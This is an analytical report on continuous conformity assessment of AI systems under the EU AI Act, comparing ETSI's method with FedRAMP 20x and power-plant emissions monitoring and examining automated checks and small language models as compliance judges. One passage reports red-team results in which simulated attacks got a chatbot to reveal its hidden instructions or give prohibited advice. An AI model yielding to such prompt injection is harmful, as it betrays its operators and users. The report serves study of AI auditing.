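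An earlier version of the method handled part of this better. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes a provider that wants at least 95% of its customer records to be complete and correctly formatted. The provider sends the auditor the raw logs, the total number of records and the number without faults, and the auditor calculates the percentage without faults. Because the auditor receives the total, it also knows the sample size.

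#### Who sees what

A conformity assessment body gets reports with test protocols, results and audit logs. A regulator gets reports on the status and any deviations from legal requirements, and the people affected get public summaries. The provider stores the measured values, comparison outcomes and reports in encrypted, searchable form.

ETSI allows three statuses: compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. Choosing one is easy when there is a single requirement, but a real system might have forty, and ETSI has no rule for combining the results. One provider could call a system that fails two of them "partially compliant", and another could call it "non-compliant".

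### When a check fails

If a measured value crosses its threshold, the provider revokes or adjusts the status and plans a correction. In ETSI's second example, the input data of a sales forecasting system has drifted, and the system must be retrained within eight days. The next cycle then shows whether the correction worked, which is a clear advantage over waiting for a yearly audit.

However, the next cycle checks only the leak rate, which ACME could bring back under 0.5% either by fixing the assistant or by making the scanner less sensitive. Both would restore the status, and only someone who examined the changes to the set-up could tell the difference. ETSI also doesn't require the provider to take a non-compliant system out of use while working on the problem. That may be right for a sales forecaster, where an error usually leads to too much or too little stock, but it would be hard to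 defend for a medical device.

### When suppliers provide part of the system

Many AI systems include parts from several companies, so ETSI's method nests the assessments. Suppose ACME's model supplier also uses the method and publishes its results at an address that software can query. ACME adds a measurement to its file that retrieves the supplier's current status, and uses the result in its own assessment. The supplier can do the same with the company that hosts its model. The assessments then form what ETSI calls a "chain of assurance", in which each company vouches only for its own part.

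This would help with the silent model swap. When the supplier deployed the new model, an assessment would run on the supplier's side, and ACME could see the new result at its next query. ACME would not need access to the model's parameters or training data, which a supplier is unlikely to share.

A system built from compliant parts is not necessarily compliant. The supplier may have tested whether its model reveals personal data from its training set, while ACME is concerned about the model repeating phone numbers from the ticket it is processing, and both companies would call this "privacy". ACME therefore needs to know which requirements, metrics and thresholds the supplier's status is based on, and still has to scan the finished assistant. It must also decide what to do if the supplier fails a check or stops answering queries. The arrangement also depends on suppliers adopting a voluntary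 method, so ACME would probably have to require it in the contract.

### Three paths to a status

ETSI describes three paths, which differ mainly in who judges the evidence.

With self-assessment, ACME reviews its own report, records the status and announces it. ETSI still requires the auditing party, here ACME itself, to be independent and objective, which is difficult for a company judging its own product. To achieve this, ETSI relies on defined roles, objective measurements and transparency.

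With third-party assessment, ACME gives an independent auditor access to the report and evidence. The auditor determines whether the system conforms and usually issues the statement about it. ACME can send the evidence through a secure interface so that the auditor's software updates the status automatically. "Where applicable", the auditor also verifies or formally accepts ACME's scope and metrics. This is probably the most useful thing an outsider can do, because an auditor who examines the set-up can ask why logs and outputs share a single threshold. From the monthly report alone, the auditor could confirm only that 0.3% is below 0.5%.

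In the certification path, an accredited certification body audits a report from either of the other two paths and decides whether to issue a certificate. This would be voluntary for ACME, since the AI Act doesn't require a certificate for either of its tools.

#### How a living certificate would work

The certification path can include a "living certificate", which the certification body's computers can renew or revoke as evidence arrives. ETSI makes the provider liable for supplying the evidence continuously and keeping it intact, and the certification body liable for assessing it impartially and applying the decision rules correctly.

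ETSI leaves those decision rules to whoever runs the certification scheme, and they are difficult to write. Suppose ACME's leak rate over four weeks is 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.6%. If every failure revokes the certificate and every pass restores it, ACME loses and regains it every other week, which is little help to a customer deciding whether to buy the product. If the scheme revokes it only after two failures in a row, ACME keeps its certificate for all four weeks, but a sudden serious leak could continue for an extra week before the scheme acts. It might work better to revoke immediately for large breaches and allow time for small ones, though somebody would still have to define "large" for every metric.

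Knoblauch and Großmann included two safeguards in the earlier version that ETSI's specification does not require on every path. An auditor always verified the scope and the technical set-up, and did so again after any change to either. The certification body kept a registry of each system's scope, agreed frequency of checks and current status. Customers could look up a certificate there, and the certification body could tell when a provider had missed a check.

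ETSI's self-assessment path has neither safeguard, which makes the method easier to adopt, especially for small companies. If a provider says it follows TS 104 008, a customer would need to ask which path it took.

### Has anyone tried it?

No company, auditor or certification body appears to have published results from running ETSI's method on an AI system in everyday use. The closest thing is a small trial reported in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (Knoblauch and Shrestha, 2025), which applied the method to a system that answers questions about medical images. The trial used part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices from IG-NB, an association of German notified bodies. A proof of concept like this can show that some of an assessor's questions can be turned into measurements, but it reveals little about how well the method would work over a year of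 updates, false alarms and disagreements with an auditor.

An earlier pilot went further but did not involve AI. Knoblauch and Großmann report that an EU project called EU-SEC tested the approach on two cloud services that let banks and regulators exchange sensitive personal data. Software collected evidence from both services and checked it against a subset of the relevant security requirements. The certifying body received the results and issued a certificate for the pilot. This is good evidence that the technical steps from measurement to certificate can work. Cloud security is an easier case, though, because people can disagree about whether a summary is accurate but not about whether storage is encrypted. The researchers acknowledged that the approach still needed human assessment and that automation had weakened some aspects of quality assessment.

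They had also built a technical demonstration for machine learning and planned a pilot on image recognition for maintaining energy infrastructure, but the pilot's results do not seem to have been published. Their more recent paper, *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026), extends the method to general-purpose models and proposes a declaration of conformity that software keeps continuously valid.

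Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who developed the method. Knoblauch and Großmann work at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, and Großmann chairs the ETSI working group on AI. The institute played a key role in writing the specification, according to its own *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. Fraunhofer also sells advice on using the method, according to ITEA's *Continuous certification for MLOps*, which describes the research project behind it. It is normal for a method's inventors to help standardise it, and they have been fairly open about its limits. But an independent trial on a system in daily use would be much stronger evidence than anything published so far.

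## What has happened where continuous evidence is already required?

Hardly anyone has tried ETSI's method on AI in everyday use, but some regulators outside AI already require repeated evidence. US power plants have measured their own smokestack emissions continuously since the 1990s. The US government has started to ask cloud companies for automated evidence every few days, and European research projects have tried to link cloud certificates to similar data. These schemes have needed rules on who tests the measuring instrument and what the operator reports when it breaks, which ACME's example barely covers.

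### Cloud services: FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is the US government programme that vets cloud services before federal agencies use them. Under its older process, Rev5, a provider describes its security measures in a plan that often runs to 800 or 1,000 pages, and an outside assessor audits them every year. In March 2025 FedRAMP launched a replacement called 20x, which relies on automated evidence. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by an engineer who took part in 20x, argues that a Rev5 plan may no longer match the service by the time anyone reads it.

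#### What providers measure, and how often

In 20x, a provider has to demonstrate a set of Key Security Indicators, each a short statement of an outcome. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider, for instance, to log and monitor every modification to the service, and to keep reviewing whether its machines limit incoming and outgoing network traffic. Software can check both, but other indicators are much harder to measure, such as executives' support for the provider's security goals.

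FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators contain no thresholds. A guidance page of the same name, *Key Security Indicators*, calls the programme "intentionally vague" about what providers should do, because cloud services differ so much. Providers choose their own measures and, in most cases, their own thresholds.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) distinguishes verification from validation. If a provider uses a firewall to limit traffic, verification confirms that the firewall rules are in place, and validation confirms that they work, for example by comparing the traffic that the firewall blocks with the traffic it lets through. A rule can be in place and still have no effect, perhaps because the traffic has another way in. ACME would need both checks for its leak scanner, since a scanner can run every week without recognising any foreign phone numbers.

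FedRAMP cut the number of indicators from 60 to 46 in 2026, but this simplified the requirements less than it seems. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), ten became ordinary rules, four on staff training became one, and one on login security merged with another. More than 150 rules apply in addition to the indicators.

How often a provider must check its service depends on the certification level. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires checks of machine-based resources at least every 7 days for Class B services (roughly the old "low" level) and at least every 3 days for Class C services (roughly the old "moderate" level). Providers at both levels must check everything else at least every 3 months. FedRAMP also recommends that Class C providers look for vulnerabilities every 14 days in components that are likely to drift and monthly in the rest.

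"Continuous" therefore means periodic here too, but the regulator sets a maximum interval, whereas Article 72 of the AI Act does not. The records are also better. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires Class C providers to supply daily figures for each indicator for up to a year, where available, while Class B providers need only supply summaries. Daily figures would show a bad week that ACME's monthly average hides.

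#### Who checks the checks

An independent assessor must examine all the indicators of a Class B or C service once a year. The assessor must review the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate. This is demanding because the assessor needs to understand how the provider's automated tests work as well as their results.

During the second pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* prohibited assessors from relying on screenshots, configuration dumps or other static output, except to judge the process that produced it. A screenshot shows one part of the system at one moment, and the provider usually chooses both. The current rules are milder, with a note telling assessors not to "simply review documentation or screenshots". Assessors can now give screenshots some weight, as long as they are not the only basis for a finding.

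The rules also changed in other ways between the proposal and the final text. FedRAMP's *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, the original proposal, called for a follow-up assessment every nine months at the moderate level, limited to significant changes since the previous one. The final version requires assessments less often, but each must cover every indicator. The proposal also required "clear pass/fail criteria" for each indicator, which the current list of what a provider must record doesn't mention. That seems a real loss, because a provider that hasn't said in advance what would count as failure can decide that a disappointing number is good enough.

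#### What happens when a check fails to run

A provider must treat a failure of its detection process as a vulnerability. If a scanner stops working, the provider has to record, assess and fix the problem, just as it would a firewall flaw. This rule prevents the most obvious abuse of automated monitoring, which is to treat missing results as a pass. Even an out-of-date statement in the security record counts as a vulnerability.

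It is less clear how quickly the provider must act. The recommended deadlines for Class C range from 2 to 192 days, depending on how much harm the vulnerability could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it. Both are hard to estimate for a broken scanner, because nobody knows what it would have found. In the meantime, the provider would at least be breaching the three-day rule.

#### What the pilots found

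The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and covered the low level. It attracted 26 complete submissions, but FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that staff reviewed only 13 of them in that time. Automation had reduced the work of producing evidence, but staff still had to read it. FedRAMP initially authorised 12 services. Quality varied from excellent to "terribly confusing", perhaps because providers designed their own measures. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told an industry event that too many submissions "were not good enough". MeriTalk reported that he also said the programme had lost more than 50 employees in a year and was down to 28.

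The second pilot, at the moderate level, was deliberately smaller. It ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) authorised the first group of services on 6 March and six more providers by late April. Reviews went much faster when the provider submitted machine-readable files in a consistent format and clearly defined what counted as a failure, and when the assessor had read the code behind the checks. This makes it odder that the final rules don't require failure criteria. Assessors liked the collaborative approach but did not know how deeply to test or how much of the service to cover.

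Teuscher led several submissions in the first pilot from inside a company. The pilot had 51 items to validate, and FedRAMP wanted automated validation for at least 80% of its requirements. His team needed only one or two full-time engineers. It collected most of its evidence through software interfaces, drew on earlier audits and used AI tools. He advises companies not to worry about a partial result on an indicator, because the aim is an accurate picture of the risk, not a perfect score.

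That is encouraging, but it is one participant's account, and Teuscher had previously worked for a company that sells FedRAMP compliance software. He does not report what share of the checks his team automated, or how the total cost compared with Rev5. His report is about preparing a submission, so we can't learn much from it about keeping the checks running for a year. He found it very useful to reuse evidence from earlier audits, while FedRAMP concluded that no participant was interested in reusing existing assessments. Both could be right if companies were happy to reuse their own data and tools but did not want to submit another auditor's conclusions.

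#### Where the scheme stands now

FedRAMP published its final rules in June 2026 and opened 20x to all providers over the summer. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the rules mandatory for everyone, including Rev5 services, from 1 January 2027 and ends new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. The rules on detecting and fixing vulnerabilities, which include the 3-day and 7-day cycles, apply from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March. FedRAMP (2026) chose the December start date to match a directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. On 1 December, FedRAMP announced plans to close out the remaining Rev5 certifications.

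The AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification under the final rules. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, counted seven certifications at the new entry level, Class A, at the start of November. Another 12 services had pilot certifications at Class B, and more than a dozen, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had them at Class C. Nearly 100 products had begun the process.

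The indicators concern the security of the cloud service, such as who can log in and whether backups work. Several of these products are AI systems, and readers could easily misread their certificates, because a certified chatbot can still give a wrong or discriminatory answer. Perplexity nevertheless presented its certification as a step in its commitment to giving public servants accurate tools.

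It is too early to say whether 20x makes services safer. FedRAMP believes it improves security, but its pilot reports do not compare breaches or undetected faults between 20x and Rev5 services. The pilots do show that companies can produce this kind of evidence and that assessors can examine it.

Better evidence also won't help if the authority ignores it. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, found that FedRAMP had authorised a large Microsoft cloud product under the old process even though the company could not fully explain how it protected sensitive data. The reviewers had complained about this gap.

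### Power stations: continuous emissions monitoring

The American rules for power stations are much older and much more exact. Under the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, a power station must surrender one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. Allowances can be worth a lot of money, so an operator can gain by underreporting its emissions. The monitoring rules, in Title 40, Part 75 of the Code of Federal Regulations, make that very difficult.

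A coal-fired unit typically has one instrument in its chimney that measures sulphur dioxide concentration and another that measures gas flow. Multiplying the two measurements, with a constant to convert the units, gives the mass emitted. The instruments take readings at least every 15 minutes, and software combines them into hourly averages. Every quarter the operator sends the hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes them.

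#### Testing the instrument

Part 75 requires several tests of a sulphur dioxide monitor:

- Every day, the operator feeds it gases of known concentration. If the error exceeds 5% of the instrument's measuring range, the monitor is "out of control", and its readings don't count until it passes again.
- Every quarter, the operator repeats this with low, medium and high concentrations, three times each. The average error at each level should be no more than 5% of the true value.
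- Once or twice a year, testers bring their own equipment and measure the same chimney gas at the same time, in at least nine runs. The monitor has to agree with them to within 10%. If it agrees to within 7.5%, the next test can wait a year instead of six months, which gives the operator a reason to buy and maintain a good instrument.

(Alternative limits apply to monitors that measure very low concentrations.)

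The comparison with the testers' equipment also serves to detect bias. If the monitor reads low by more than chance would explain, the operator must multiply all later readings by a correction factor:

factor = 1 + (average shortfall ÷ monitor's average reading)

Suppose the testers measure 420 parts per million on average and the monitor reads 400. The shortfall is 20, so the factor is 1.05, and the operator has to raise every reading by 5% until a later test gives a different result. If the monitor reads too high, the operator gets no corresponding reduction and must repair the instrument to get lower figures.

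#### Filling in missing data

Monitors break down, and operators have to take them out of service for repairs. Part 75 does not allow a blank in the record. The operator has to enter a substitute value, which depends on how long the gap lasts and how reliable the monitor has been over roughly the past year of operation. These are the standard rules for sulphur dioxide:

| Share of operating hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
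|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | The 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 90% to just under 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | The 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 80% to just under 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
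| Below 80% | The highest concentration the unit could potentially emit | The same |

Suppose a monitor that normally reads about 400 parts per million fails for 30 hours. If it has worked 97% of the time, and one reading in ten over the last 720 hours was above 520, the operator enters 520 for each missing hour. If it has worked only 75% of the time, the operator might have to enter 2,000. At 2,000, the company needs five times as many allowances for those hours as with a working monitor.

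The regulator doesn't need to find out why the monitor failed, because the penalty is the same for genuine and deliberate breakdowns and rises the more often they happen. Short gaps in an otherwise good record carry almost no penalty, so the rule doesn't punish ordinary maintenance.

Sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations have fallen by more than 90% since 1990, mostly because of the cap on emissions, equipment that removes sulphur from the exhaust, and the replacement of coal by natural gas. Monitoring made the cap enforceable and trading possible, since a company buying an allowance from another needs to know that both count a ton the same way.

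### European trials of continuous cloud certification

Several years before 20x, two EU research projects tried to build something similar. EU-SEC, which ran from 2017 to 2019, produced the pilot certificate for cloud services that Knoblauch and Großmann described. Their design relied on an auditor to approve the measuring set-up and on a registry to reveal missed checks. Unlike Part 75, it did not substitute a value when a check was missed.

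MEDINA ran from 2020 to 2023 and covered more of the process. Its tools helped providers find metrics for each requirement, collected evidence from cloud services, compared it with target values and updated the certificate's status. Bosch and the Austrian software company Fabasoft tried out the tools. The project designed them for a planned EU certification scheme for cloud services (EUCS). In the 2020 draft, the scheme's highest assurance level included automated monitoring of some requirements.

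Neither project led to a continuous certificate that cloud providers must hold to sell their services in the EU. The planned scheme stalled in a dispute over whether the most trusted providers should have to be immune from non-European law, and the EU had not adopted it when MEDINA ended. That dispute had nothing to do with monitoring, so the lack of adoption is not good evidence that the technique failed. But the technique was unfinished, since MEDINA left the problem of collecting evidence uniformly to its successor, EMERALD.

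FedRAMP already controlled access to a large group of customers, so companies had an immediate reason to take part even when the rules were unfinished. The European projects had working prototypes, but no customer required the result.

### What carries over to AI

Parts of AI compliance closely resemble cloud security. Software can check which version of a model is running, whether logging is on and who has access to the logs. For ACME's recruitment tool, it can also test whether the system can reject an applicant before a recruiter clicks "approve". A provider could run all of these checks every three days, as a Class C service does, and an assessor could read the code that performs them.

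ACME's leak scanner is more like a gas monitor, because it produces a number that could be wrong. ACME could test it in much the same way by adding 100 invented tickets with known phone numbers to each weekly scan. If the scanner found 80 of them, ACME could correct its measured rate of 0.3% by dividing it by 0.8, which gives about 0.38%. If it found 50, the corrected rate would be 0.6%, and the assistant would fail. The correction assumes that the scanner misses real phone numbers as often as invented ones. Because customers keep writing phone numbers in new ways, while sulphur dioxide is the same substance in every chimney, this is a much bigger assumption than the one behind testing a gas monitor with a cylinder of reference gas.

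The rule on missing data also transfers well, with one adjustment. An operator pays for every ton it reports, so a higher substitute value always means a higher payment. ACME only has to stay under 0.5%, so a higher value makes no difference if it still passes. The substitute value would therefore have to be high enough that ACME might fail. ACME might have to enter its worst weekly result of the past year for a single missed scan, and a failing value if it misses several. Where there is no number to substitute, FedRAMP's approach of treating the broken check as a fault is probably better.

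Fairness and human oversight are harder to measure. Assessors have no sample of known fairness to test the instrument with. ACME can count how many applicants from each group its tool shortlists, but people can reasonably disagree about which differences are unjustified, and the legal answer may depend on facts that aren't in the data. If the log shows that a recruiter approved a rejection after two seconds, the recruiter may not have looked, or the applicant may have lacked a required licence and two seconds was enough. Measuring these things more often wouldn't settle what the results mean, and how far anyone can measure such requirements at all is a separate problem.

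FedRAMP has a smaller version of this problem with indicators such as executive support, and it doesn't rely on software to solve it. Every three months, providers review the parts that machines can't check. Assessors are supposed to question the people who made the decisions and check their answers through independent research. An AI provider could do the same for oversight, for instance by asking experienced recruiters to re-examine a sample of rejected applications each quarter.

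Regulators also have to decide how much to prescribe. Part 75 specifies the quantities, the tests and the permitted errors, so plants' figures can be compared. This is feasible because every plant emits the same few gases. AI systems vary at least as much as cloud services, so regulators will probably have to let providers choose many of their own metrics. They should then expect the uneven quality that FedRAMP saw in its first pilot. FedRAMP limits this problem with fixed intervals and a yearly technical review by an outsider. The AI Act gives most providers of high-risk systems the same freedom to choose metrics, without either safeguard.

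## Which legal requirements can be measured, and how good are the instruments?

Some of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 9 to 15, are much easier to measure than others. A program can check whether ACME's recruitment tool keeps logs. It can also estimate how often the tool overlooks a good applicant, although the estimate may be wrong. Whether recruiters supervise the tool effectively is a matter of judgement, and two sensible people could watch the same recruiters and disagree.

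| How to check it | Examples from the Act | A check on ACME's recruitment tool | What a pass can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program reads the answer directly | Logs (Article 12), up-to-date documentation (Article 11) | Logging is on, and the running version matches the documented one | The logs lack the details that would explain a decision |
| Someone estimates it from the system's behaviour | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15), bias (Article 10) | The tool overlooks qualified men and qualified women equally often | The records of who was qualified are themselves biased |
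| Someone judges it | Effective oversight (Article 14), acceptable remaining risk (Article 9) | Recruiters overrule the tool when they should | Recruiters overrule it often, but in the wrong cases |

The table sorts individual checks because most articles need several kinds of check. Article 14, for example, requires that people can stop the tool, which a program can test. It also requires that they can notice when the tool goes wrong, which ACME could estimate, and that their oversight is effective, which a person has to judge.

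*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that existing tools' coverage drops when they move from classifying a system to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A few questions can often establish that a recruitment tool is high-risk, but showing that it complies requires evidence about data, logs and working practices.

### Checks that a program can make directly

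Direct checks take few resources and give consistent results, and ACME could run them every hour. But they usually confirm only that something exists, while the Act requires it to serve a purpose. Article 12, for instance, requires logs that help to identify risks. *Governance-as-Code* describes an advisory chatbot whose operators did not log the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects each answer. Two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and nobody could later trace the reason. A check that only confirmed that logs existed would not have detected the missing setting.

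Direct checks also depend on access to the model. If ACME runs its language model on its own servers, a program can compare the model file with the documented one. If ACME rents the model, the program can check only the version name that the supplier reports. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues studied this problem with staff at a bank. They point out that the Act entitles a company that builds on someone else's model only to high-level documentation, while the authorities can get a more detailed version. A check that takes one provider a minute may be impossible for another with the same legal duty, unless its contract with the supplier gives it more access.

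### Properties that someone has to estimate

Accuracy, bias and data leaks show up only in what a system does, so a provider has to estimate them from a sample of its behavior. ACME can measure some of the errors its instruments make, for example by testing its leak scanner on invented tickets. Other problems come from the choice of metric.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that makes no mistakes shortlists 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The tool looks biased if ACME compares shortlisting rates, but not if ACME compares error rates, which are zero for both groups. To equalise the shortlisting rates, the tool would have to reject some qualified men or shortlist some unqualified women. A program can calculate either metric, but choosing between them is a legal and moral decision.

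Comparing error rates also requires ACME to know who was qualified. The employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but almost never how well the people it rejected would have performed. If ACME treated recruiters' past decisions as the right answers, a tool that perfectly copied the recruiters' prejudices would get a perfect score.

ETSI's sales forecasting example has a similar gap. Its requirement concerns accuracy and robustness, but the metric is the Population Stability Index, which compares the data the system receives now with the data it learned from:

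PSI = sum over all categories of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *q* is a category's share of the training data and *p* is its share of recent data. If returning customers made up half of the training data but make up three quarters of recent orders, the index is about 0.27, which exceeds the limit of 0.20. ETSI's sample report happens to show the same value.

The index measures whether the inputs have changed, so it can mislead about accuracy in both directions. When the customer mix shifts, the index rises, but forecasts may stay accurate because the system has learned how both groups of customers behave. If a competitor cuts its prices, the same customers may look at the same products but buy fewer of them. Unless the system's inputs include competitors' prices, the index could then stay near zero while the forecasts become much too high. The index is still useful as an early warning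 because it is available before the week's sales are known, but ACME would also need to compare forecasts with actual sales, which it can do a week later.

### Requirements that need judgement

Human oversight is the hardest of the Act's requirements to measure, and existing lists of checks mostly leave out the difficult part. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the requirements down into 66 ways of verifying compliance. It labels 53 of them controls, which examine procedures, documents and safeguards, and 13 tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven methods for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time and that secure logs record what the system does. A company could satisfy all seven even if its recruiters approved every ranking without reading it.

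The share of controls doesn't show how much of the Act needs human judgement, because a program could carry out many of them. It could check role-based access or version records, but not whether a design respects fundamental rights. Some of the tests also measure less than their names suggest. The fairness test verifies only that the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups, so a provider could pass it with terrible results. Buscemi and colleagues present their list as a reusable starting point rather than a complete set of checks, which seems the right way to use it.

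ACME could estimate how well it meets part of the oversight requirement by giving recruiters 20 invented applications with deliberately wrong rankings and counting how many they correct. Correcting 16 would be much better evidence of oversight than a log showing that they opened every file. Someone would still have to decide whether 16 is enough, and whether recruiters who catch an obviously bad ranking would also catch a subtle one.

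Software can do even less to determine whether a risk is acceptable. ACME might establish precisely that its tool overlooks 4% of qualified applicants. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many qualified applicants the recruiters overlooked before they had the tool, whether a rejected applicant can ask for a second look, and whether the mistakes keep affecting the same people. Better measurement would help answer these questions, but it wouldn't determine how much harm is tolerable.

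### Can every requirement become a metric?

ETSI assumes that providers can turn requirements into metrics for any type of AI system. This could mean only that a provider can always find something relevant to count, which is probably true. ACME, for example, can count how often recruiters overrule its tool. But a "conformant" status based on metrics alone requires a stronger assumption, that the count tracks the requirement closely enough for a good number to mean compliance.

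ETSI's examples vary in how easily they can be measured: an audit trail for tracing errors, a self-driving system that works in bad weather, a hiring system free of gender bias, and a clear rationale for a credit decision. A program can check much of the audit trail. Engineers can estimate performance in bad weather, and gender bias once somebody has chosen a definition. For the credit decision, a program can establish only that the system gave a rationale. It is much harder to measure whether an applicant would find the rationale clear and whether it was the real reason for the decision.

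ETSI works through only two examples in detail, leaks and drift, and both involve a quantity that software can estimate. Its method accepts only requirements that can yield metrics, so a requirement that can't may drop out of the assessment before anyone has a chance to notice the problem.

Punzi and colleagues' work on recruitment gives an idea of how much might disappear. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions, which developers answer with evidence. Software could produce some of that evidence, such as bias test results. But one question is what developers assume about which features of an applicant predict job performance. There is no threshold for a good answer, so a compliance officer has to read it and decide whether it makes sense.

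The strong version of ETSI's assumption therefore looks false for an important part of the Act, but the method could still cover logs, versions, error rates and leaks.

### Rules as code

*Governance-as-Code* is the most detailed attempt in this area to automate the Act's technical requirements. It contains 43 criteria, each of which a program evaluates as a pass or a fail:

| Subject | Criteria |
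|---|---|
| Origin and documentation of data | 7 |
| Bias and transparency in outputs | 5 |
| Human oversight | 7 |
| Robustness against attacks and misuse | 9 |
| Risk management | 8 |
| Logging | 7 |

Every result goes into a record that names the article it concerns. Some criteria are simple, such as whether the supplier of the underlying model has published the summary of its training data that the Act requires. Others need a number that the Act doesn't supply. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the framework turns this into a threshold:

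threshold = the higher of (minimum level) and (level the provider claimed − tolerated drop)

Suppose ACME claims in its documentation that its tool resists 95% of attacks, ACME tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points, and a published benchmark supports a minimum of 90%. The threshold is then 92%. ACME has to record all three numbers and their sources so that an auditor can challenge them. This is better than an unexplained limit. But a provider that claims less gets a lower threshold, so a credible minimum is essential. For many uses, nobody has agreed on one.

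#### How the framework measures bias

Bias in free text is harder to measure because there is no list of right answers. The framework uses eight proxies, such as how positive the advice is, how much it discusses risks compared with opportunities, and how often it hedges. A program sends the system the same request many times, changing only the customer's apparent age, income, origin or gender. The system fails if any proxy differs between groups by more than chance would explain.

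The test can find problems that nobody would notice in a single conversation. In the advisory chatbot, three of the eight measures depended on who seemed to be asking. But the test could also count a fair difference as a failure. For example, advice about long-term investments should probably be more cautious for a 70-year-old than for a 30-year-old.

A different weakness is that the rule for passing favors providers that test less. A provider that sends 20 requests is much more likely to pass than one that sends 500, because small samples rarely show a statistically significant difference. To prevent this, someone would have to set a minimum number of requests and a largest acceptable difference. Paul and Nandy, who proposed the framework, accept that its eight measures will miss other forms of bias.

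#### What the evaluation found

Paul and Nandy compared the framework with manual audits of two company systems. For the chatbot, the framework reproduced all eight of the auditors' findings in 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of those hours reviewing failures the checks had flagged, so even this highly automated audit was mostly human work. One finding came from 200 simulated attacks, of which 23% got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and 8% got it to give prohibited advice.

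For the other system, which wrote marketing copy, the framework reproduced all four of the auditors' findings. Paul and Nandy classify this system as limited-risk, so the requirements for high-risk systems don't legally apply to it, but three of the four findings cite those requirements. The fourth finding, that the texts lacked a machine-readable mark identifying them as AI-generated, concerns a duty that does apply. A program can execute a rule correctly without establishing that the rule is relevant, and the framework leaves lawyers to classify each system.

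The evaluation covered only two systems, both with serious faults, so it doesn't show how the checks perform on a compliant system. The paper doesn't report how many flagged failures were false alarms. That number matters because a tool that flagged nearly everything would also reproduce all of an auditor's findings.

#### What a passed check proves

A pass shows that the system met the encoded criterion, at the chosen threshold, on the day of the check. Paul and Nandy similarly warn against misplaced confidence. In the chatbot's case, staff reviewed only 50 of 12,000 daily answers, which the framework calculated was too few. The company would pass if it reviewed enough answers. But the oversight criteria, which cover matters such as review deadlines, sample sizes and reviewers' workload, don't measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, and neither does Buscemi and colleagues' list.

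A failed automated check is often more informative than a passed one. If a check finds that logs are missing, that finding holds whatever else is true of the system. Automated rules are therefore probably most useful for finding problems early, and weaker as proof that there are none.

### Language models as judges

A fixed rule can't be used to determine whether a reply is misleading, so several researchers have tried using a language model as the judge. The judge model scores another system's output, or a document about the system, against a criterion. This could extend automated monitoring to requirements that need judgement, if the model scores accurately enough.

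#### Small models

Dussert tested four small models as judges. Each can run on a single laptop, so no customer data has to leave the company. She prepared 49 prompts and replies, some clearly acceptable, some clear violations and some borderline. They covered five criteria: transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation and prompt injection (instructions that try to make a system ignore its rules). Each model answered four yes-or-no questions about each case, and Dussert compared its answers with her own.

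She then repeated the test with the questions reversed and again with them in a mixed order. Neither change should affect the answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with her.

| Judge model | Original order | Reversed | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini (Microsoft) | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| gemma3:4b (Google) | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b (Alibaba) | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
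| mistral:7b (Mistral) | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

The largest model, Mistral's, scored barely above the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Its scores on all five criteria were also identical in all three orders. This could mean that the model gives the same answers whatever the input, but Dussert doesn't report the answers in enough detail to confirm it.

The order of the questions mattered even more on single criteria. Microsoft's model agreed with Dussert on 77.5% of the privacy questions in the original order and 52.5% in the mixed order. Google's model's agreement on transparency also fell by 25 percentage points. A monitoring system that used such a model as its judge could report a fall in compliance when only the order of the questions had changed.

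Some judges also contradicted themselves. A model would write that a reply didn't mention its limitations, then mark the reply as compliant on that point. A program can catch some of these contradictions without being given the right answer, so checking for them is an easy way to test a judge's quality.

Dussert proposes assigning each criterion to the judge that handles it best. This raised agreement to 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for the best single judge. However, she chose the judges and measured the improvement on the same 49 cases. Picking the best judge for each criterion can't do worse on those cases than using one judge throughout, so the gain is weak evidence that the method would do better on new cases.

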